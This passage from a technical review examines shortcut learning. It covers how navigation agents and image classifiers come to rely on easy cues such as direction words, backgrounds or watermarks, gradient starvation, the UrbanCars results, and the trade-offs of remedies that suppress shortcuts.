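This has the same form as Lian and colleagues' bound for robot policies. It counts only the information the landmark adds to the other cues, however informative the landmark would be alone. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) derives the counterpart for contrastive losses. If a model already has an ideal score based on one input, the ideal correction for a second input is the log ratio of the outcome's probability given both inputs to its probability given only the first.

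Zhu and colleagues reproduce an R2R instruction that can illustrate both extremes. It includes the step "turn right and walk down the hallway". If the hallway is the only opening on the right, the word "right" and the layout already determine the action. No uncertainty remains, so the word "hallway" cannot reduce the loss.

The same instruction begins "Walk through the door by the sink", with no direction word to show which door is meant. If the room has two equally likely doors, the uncertainty is ln 2 = 0.69 nats, and the mention of the sink removes all of it. But if nine in ten training routes from similar rooms used the larger door, the uncertainty would be only 0.33 nats, and an agent could ignore the sink, always choose the larger door, and usually be right.

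Averaging the loss over a route further shrinks the penalty for ignoring a landmark, so a small difference in training loss can accompany a large difference in success. Suppose one of a route's 20 decisions is an even fork. Ignoring the landmark raises the average loss by only 0.69/20, or about 0.035, but the agent takes the wrong door on half of such routes.

### The cheapest way to satisfy an auxiliary loss

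Auxiliary losses can be checked the same way, by asking which cue would most easily satisfy the loss and whether that cue is related to the landmark.

For progress prediction, the simplest cue is often the number of steps taken. R2R routes take four to six steps, so an agent could divide its step count by five. If progress means the share of steps completed, this estimate is never off by more than 0.2, even though it uses neither the instruction nor the images. In RxR, the share of the text already used would be a better guide, as explained earlier. A landmark that marked a definite point on the route might help, but only as far as it improved on these estimates. These are inferences, and there appears to be no published test of which cues an agent uses after training on progress prediction.

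Instruction reconstruction requires the model to produce the instruction from the path or from the agent's internal state. The model can predict much of an instruction from ordinary phrasing and can infer the turns from the path's geometry. After "turn left and go through the", it can guess "door" without seeing one. Van den Oord and colleagues caution more generally that models required to reconstruct every detail use much of their capacity to model the data's complexity and often ignore the context. An image may contain thousands of bits of information, whereas a label for one of 1,024 categories contains only ten. Similarly, much of a writer's choice of words has nothing to do with the route.

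Speaker models, which generate instructions for paths, provide some indirect evidence. Hahn and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues found most of these models did about as well as a template-filling program and far worse than people. The same paper also cites a study that found the models' visual grounding was poor. But these models are separate generators, not navigators with a reconstruction loss. The loss could be even easier to satisfy in a navigator, which can copy the instruction's words without using the scene if its state already contains them.

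In masked-word prediction, the easiest cue to use depends on which words are hidden. To predict a hidden "left" or "right", the model should need to use the path, whereas a neighbouring noun is often enough to predict words like "through". For a hidden landmark, the other words narrow the choice to likely objects, and the images narrow it to visible ones. A model that names the most conspicuous object on the path will often be right. This connects a word with the sight of an object, but the model goes from the object to the word, whereas a navigating agent has the word and must find the place.

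The spatial loss from Hahn and colleagues is the only one of these auxiliary losses with word-by-word navigation results from before and after it was added, and it changed the response to swapped directions by no more than noise. Training may have taught VLN-BERT to name a turn correctly but done little to reward using that knowledge to choose a path, since landmarks were usually enough.

### How real models differ from the ideal

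These calculations leave out what a model already knows. When direction swaps make a landmark worth 0, the loss rewards neither learning nor unlearning it, so a model pretrained on millions of captioned images may keep using it. For instance, the scoring model from Zhao and colleagues recognised wrong names of things about as well with training on direction swaps as without it.

Training also stops before models reach the ideal score, and then the number of negatives matters. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) notes that the information InfoNCE measures cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, and may be far below the true amount even when that limit is high enough. In the earlier example, the two words together carry 2.13 units of information on average, but with four candidates the loss can fall by at most 1.39. If the model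 learns landmarks first, learning direction words can lower the loss by only another 0.09, which may be too little to change the model much.

A lower loss does not guarantee more balanced use of cues either. Among the 33 encoders that Robinson and colleagues trained on coloured shapes, those with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse.

The most direct test for navigation would train two copies of one VLN-BERT checkpoint, adding random wrong paths for one and direction-swapped instructions for the other. If the calculation holds for real agents, the first copy should rely more on nouns than the second does, and less on direction words.

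## What happens when one of several cues is suppressed

The log-ratio result describes a model that has finished learning. A real model learns in small steps and may never reach that point, and what it learns early limits what it can learn later. Suppressing one cue therefore also affects how much the model learns from the others.

### Gradient starvation

Suppose an agent at a fork adds up the evidence from two cues, the direction word and the landmark, and both always point to the correct side. Call their total contribution z. With the usual cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), each training step strengthens both cues in proportion to the remaining error:

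error = 1 / (1 + e^z)

At the start, z is 0 and the error is 0.5. Once z reaches 4, the error is 0.018, so the agent learns about 1/28 as much from the same example.

The two contributions can grow at different speeds. In a linear model, the speed also depends on the square of the cue's size in the input. If the direction word has size 2 and the landmark has size 0.5, the direction word's contribution grows 16 times as fast. When the total reaches 4, the direction word supplies 3.76 of it and the landmark 0.24. If the landmark had been the only cue, training to the same loss would have raised its contribution to 4.

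In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. They demonstrated this with a small network that sorted points in a plane into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser failed to restore its use of the vertical coordinate. Their own penalty, spectral decoupling, limited the response to the dominant feature, which allowed the response to the other to grow.

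Pezeshki and colleagues' proof assumes a very wide network, two classes and two interacting features. They also point out that starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker features prevents overfitting if the dominant feature stays reliable after training.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* named the effect and described how common features can keep a network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative. Direction words probably have this advantage too, since "left" occurs in far more instructions than "piano".

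To see what a remedy might do, suppose the agent also has a third cue of size 1, its memory of which way it usually turned in this corridor. The table gives each cue's contribution when training stops at a total of 4, with and without direction words in the training data.

| Cue | All three cues | Direction words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction word | 3.05 | – |
| Remembered turn | 0.76 | 3.20 |
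| Landmark | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Both remaining contributions grow by a factor of 4.2, so the remembered turn's contribution is still four times the landmark's. On a route where the remembered turn is wrong, the first agent would choose correctly, because 3.05 + 0.19 − 0.76 is positive, but the second would choose incorrectly.

### Why the easier cue can win

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a cue predicts the answer from the cue's availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it. A model may prefer a more available cue even when it is less predictive.

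In the example above, a cue's size stands for its availability. Alavi's linear model suggests that availability should not matter if each cue is sometimes wrong in training and there is unlimited data. A cue that is right in a share ρ of examples then contributes ln[ρ/(1 − ρ)], whatever its size. A landmark that is right 99% of the time would contribute 4.6, and a direction word that is right 90% of the time would contribute 2.2. If every cue is always right in training, the contributions are instead proportional to the squares of the sizes, so the most available cue dominates.

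Navigation data is probably closer to the second case, because it contains few routes on which following a simple cue takes the agent the wrong way. A large model may also memorise those few routes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives two reasons why large models are more prone to shortcuts, such memorisation and noise in the intended feature. Landmarks are noisy in this sense because a piano looks different from one building to the next and the agent has to find it before using it, whereas the word "left" is always the same.

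### Two shortcuts in pictures of cars

The best-known demonstration that suppressing one cue can increase errors from another comes from image classification. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which a model must classify each car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background with an object beside it. In training, the background matched the type of car in 95% of pictures (an alley for a sedan, a forest road for a truck), and the object also matched in 95% (a fire hydrant for a sedan, a cow for a truck). The two cues varied independently, so both were misleading in only 0.25% of the pictures, or 20 of 8,000.

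The three gaps show how many percentage points accuracy drops, compared with pictures mixed as in training, when the background, the object, or both are misleading. A negative gap means accuracy rose. The remedies in the table use labels that mark which pictures have a misleading cue. GroupDRO gives the most weight in training to the group with the largest error, SUBG discards pictures to balance the groups, and DI (domain-independent training) learns a separate classifier for each value of the labelled cue.

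| Training | Cue labelled | Accuracy, training mix | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| DI | background | 94.7% | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| SUBG | background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| GroupDRO | object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| DI | object | 94.2% | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
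| SUBG | object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| GroupDRO | both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DI | both | 89.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| SUBG | both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Every method that used labels for only one cue narrowed that cue's gap and widened the other cue's gap. Labels for both cues narrowed all three gaps, but accuracy on the familiar mix fell by at least 6 points.

These gaps look like substitution, but exposure could also produce them. A model given ordinary training classified 82% of pictures correctly when only the background was misleading and 28% when the object was misleading too. A model that stopped using the object, and changed nothing else, should score between those figures whenever the background is misleading. With object labels, accuracy when only the background was misleading was 64% for GroupDRO, 58% for DI and 33% for SUBG, all within that range. The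 results with background labels also fall within the corresponding range. The models may have relied on the background no more than before, but without the object cue that used to counteract it.

SUBG with object labels comes closest to substitution. Its accuracy when both cues were misleading barely changed (28% before, 31% after), while its background errors rose steeply. But balancing the groups would leave SUBG only about 800 pictures to train on, so it may also have learned less about cars. DI with background labels fits substitution less well. Its accuracy when both cues were misleading rose from 28% to 70%, so it must have come to rely more on the car or less on the two cues overall.

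A small change in training can make a remedy suppress the wrong cue. EIIL, which uses no labels, trains a model briefly and uses its predictions to guess which pictures contain a shortcut. After one pass through the data, the brief model's answers matched the background in 83% of pictures and the object in 61%. After a second pass, both figures were about 71%. When the brief training stopped after one pass, EIIL cut the background gap to 4.2 points and raised the object gap to 24.7. When the only change was to add a second pass, EIIL raised the background gap to 21.5 points and cut the object gap to 6.8.

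Li and colleagues found the same pattern in ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, but the effects were much smaller. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark, which models use to recognise cartons. Training on pictures with altered textures made models rely less on texture but increased the advantage a watermark gave to cartons from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the increase amounts to three pictures.

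*MiMu* (2025), which proposes a remedy for multiple shortcuts, describes the effect of their interactions as unknown. It suggests that adding a weak shortcut might make a model rely less on a strong one.

### Edits that cover only some shortcuts

Alavi derives a condition for when fixing one cue makes another look worse. The remedy here is to train on edited examples in which a shortcut, such as the background, varies at random. The edit "covers" that shortcut, and the model learns to ignore it. For a given test example, the margin is

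margin = intended cue + uncovered shortcuts that agree − uncovered shortcuts that mislead

The model answers correctly if the margin is positive. Suppressing a shortcut that favored the correct answer reduces the margin by the shortcut's strength, so a correct answer becomes wrong if the original margin was no larger than that strength.

Suppose the intended cue has strength 3 and two shortcuts have strengths 4 and 2. If only the stronger shortcut misleads, covering the weaker one lowers the margin from 1 to −1, as in the earlier example of exposure. Covering the stronger one instead leaves only a shortcut that is weaker than the intended cue, so the model is right on every example whose intended cue is intact, and no further edits are needed.

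In the linear model, covering a shortcut never changes the relative strength of the remaining cues, so all new errors come from exposure. Covering a shortcut also never lowers the worst-case margin. In this example, the margin is −3 when both shortcuts are uncovered and misleading, and covering either one raises it.

The results for the bird photographs described earlier fit this account. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%, but raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 85.8%. When Alavi covered the background as well, worst-group accuracy rose to 98.2%.

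In a larger test, Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured tint or a border. Alavi tried all 16 combinations of covered shortcuts and compared accuracy before and after covering one more. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. When the newly covered shortcut had pointed to the right answer and another still pointed to the wrong one, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Subtracting the measured strength of the covered shortcut predicted the size of the changes fairly well (a correlation of 0.85). Exposure therefore seems to explain most of the pattern in these networks, though real shifts in reliance could account for some of the rest.

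The theory was wrong only about examples whose misleading cues were all covered. It predicted that covering a shortcut would not affect accuracy on these examples, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points. These networks were poor at recognising the animals themselves, and the shortcuts had been preventing mistakes.

Removing a cue from one part of a model may not remove its influence. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) ran a classifier on a picture and on a copy without a given cue. They then replaced the original picture's internal states at the cue's location with those from the copy, one layer at a time. In early layers, the replacement undid most of the cue's effect on the answer. Beyond roughly 60% of the network's depth, it usually did not, because the cue's influence had spread to other locations.

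Their own remedy resets those states before the influence spreads too far. On UrbanCars, it raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 77.3%. Removing the cue from the picture reached only 63.8% and lowered accuracy on pictures with agreeing cues from 98.3% to 90.7%. The π0.5 robot policy showed similar persistence. After Zhang and colleagues cut the direct route, its gripper still closed at the old place in many episodes. What looks like a new shortcut after a remedy may therefore be a remnant of the old one.

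### From pictures to agents

Sequential agents and image classifiers often learn from the same kind of loss, so gradient starvation should affect both. Some robot policies instead learn to predict continuous movements, which the proof by Pezeshki and colleagues does not cover. The basic argument still seems plausible for these policies, because once a policy has used one cue to remove an error, that error no longer provides a training signal for learning another cue.

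A classifier makes one decision per image, while an agent makes a series of decisions, each of which changes what it sees next. A small shift in an agent's reliance on a cue can therefore look like a large change in its final score. If an agent must get ten independent decisions right to complete a route, it completes about 60% of routes when it is right 95% of the time at each decision, but only 35% when it is right 90% of the time. Scoring the first decision at which two cues disagree would make an agent's results easier to compare with those from UrbanCars.

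Acting in sequence may also weaken shortcuts. In UrbanCars, the dataset fixes how often the cues agree, but an agent that takes its own actions in training creates some of the disagreement itself. After a wrong turn, the number of steps taken no longer shows how much of the route is done, and the next direction word may not lead towards the goal. Under teacher forcing, the agent never leaves the correct route, so it does not encounter these conflicts. Student forcing might therefore reduce starvation compared with teacher forcing. It restored the benefit of images in the R2R agent that Thomason and colleagues tested, but they did not measure which cues the agent used.

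The cues also differ in whether a remedy can safely randomise them. It can randomise the background behind a car, but not a direction word that the route depends on.

The pattern carries over to agents only in some experiments. Guidance that strengthens the whole instruction apparently made π0.5 rely more on a remembered location for one object but not for another, and the remedies applied to VLN-BERT showed no trade-off between its reliance on direction words and its reliance on nouns.

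### Higher scores without a change in reliance

A remedy may also improve results without changing which cues a model uses. The best-known case is visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. These models often guess from the question alone, answering "yellow" whenever they are asked the colour of a banana. Several remedies therefore train the model to respond to the parts of the picture that people marked as relevant.

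Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested these remedies in *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*. When they kept the training method but replaced the relevant regions with irrelevant or random ones, accuracy improved about as much as with the correct regions. They conclude that the gains came from regularisation, with the extra loss stopping the model from fitting the usual answers too closely, rather than from better grounding.

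A sham remedy of this kind shows that a gain does not depend on the content of the hints. It doesn't prove that correct hints have no effect on grounding, since two versions of a model can reach the same score in different ways. The model's image features may also be too poor to represent the marked object, in which case a correct hint would help little. One could reasonably object that the experiment tested those features as much as the idea of visual hints.

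A partly similar result appears in navigation, where pretraining on routes paired with the wrong instructions still helped agents, though less than correct pairs did. Part of the benefit of pretraining therefore does not require the instructions to match the route.

Alavi's experiments suggest that the importance of choosing the right edits varies by task. On the bird photographs, edits chosen at random from the available library raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 76.3%, while edits aimed at the shortcuts raised it to 98.2%. Some of the random edits would have affected a shortcut by chance, so the general benefit of editing is probably smaller than this 9.8-point gain. Choosing specific edits did not help in a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on a test with misleading word overlap was 59.0% with ordinary training, 64.7% with every kind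 of rewriting, and 62.4% to 62.8% when Alavi's methods selected the rewrites.

A control for Hahn and colleagues' spatial loss would be easy to build. It would hide the same number of words, chosen at random, for the same number of passes. If the control improved navigation success as much as the original loss, the choice of words would not explain the gain.

The sham would still not show which cues the agent uses. The next table lists what each explanation predicts for other measurements taken before and after a remedy. Reliance here is relative to the agent's success rate, so a general improvement does not count as a shift in reliance.

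| Measurement | Substitution | Exposure | Regularisation | Better grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the old shortcut | falls | falls | unchanged | usually falls |
| Reliance on the new shortcut, with the old cue masked in both tests | rises | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged or falls |
| Following a landmark to a new place | unchanged | unchanged | rises only with overall success | rises |
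| Gain from the sham remedy | could go either way | could go either way | about the same | smaller |

The second measurement distinguishes substitution from exposure, because masking the old cue before the intervention reveals any shortcut that the cue had been overriding. The third requires either a scene that researchers can change or pairs of routes with the named landmark in different places. All of the measurements require several training runs.

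### What would prevent substitution, and at what cost

According to Alavi's theory, edits prevent shortcut substitution once the intended cue outweighs the combined effect of the shortcuts they don't cover. Covering every shortcut guarantees this but is not always necessary. Researchers should first cover the strongest shortcuts, which they can find by measuring how much each edit changes the model's score.

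Researchers can only test the edits they think of. In a version of the cat and dog task with eight shortcuts, covering four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. No method can find every shortcut from the training data alone, because two worlds with identical training data can differ in which cue stays reliable.

Edits can also be wrong. Suppose a program deletes "left" from "turn left at the piano" in a corridor with openings on both sides, and keeps the left turn as the correct answer. The example now teaches the agent that the instruction doesn't determine the turn. Let p be how often the intended cue is right and r the combined reliability of the uncovered shortcuts when they all agree. In the linear model, the largest share of faulty edits that training can tolerate is

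(p − r) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.95 and one remaining shortcut is right 90% of the time, the limit is about 5.6%. If no shortcut remains, r is 0.5 and the limit is 50%. Results on the bird photographs confirmed that partial coverage is fragile. With only the background covered, making 5% of the edits faulty lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi originally estimated the limit there at 10%, and the estimate fell to 3% only after a later correction for unequal class sizes.

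Automatically generated edits are less effective than exact ones. On UrbanCars, they raised accuracy in the worst group from 20.0% to 72.0%, while exact edits raised it to 94.1%. On the datasets with generated background changes, only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the background to the other kind.

Ignoring shortcuts lowers accuracy on familiar data, where shortcuts help, even when every edit is correct. Ordinary training scored 99.2% on familiar cat and dog pictures, but the animals alone supported only about 73%. The loss can be much smaller if the intended cue is strong. Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate final layer for each kind of edit and combines them according to the picture. On UrbanCars it reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points and lost only 0.9 points of accuracy on the familiar mix, although it requires knowing the types of shortcut in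 advance.

The alternative is to train on data in which the cues disagree, which directly counteracts starvation. In the first example, the direction word contributed 3.76 and the landmark 0.24. When the two disagree and the landmark is right, the error is 0.97, so one such case influences the next training step as much as 54 cases in which they agree.

Examples in which the cues disagree are rare in ordinarily collected data, and discarding the rest is wasteful. If SUBG balances every combination of cues in UrbanCars, it can keep only about 80 of the 8,000 pictures, which would explain its accuracy of 71.1%. Collecting new examples takes more work as the number of cues grows. Three shortcut cues that can each suggest the right or wrong action give eight combinations, and a robot operator would have to demonstrate a correct movement for each. Chen and colleagues avoided some of this work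 by mirroring simulated scenes. Datasets built from photographs don't allow this, but annotators could write new instructions for existing routes, choosing forks where the landmark indicates a different direction from the usual turn.
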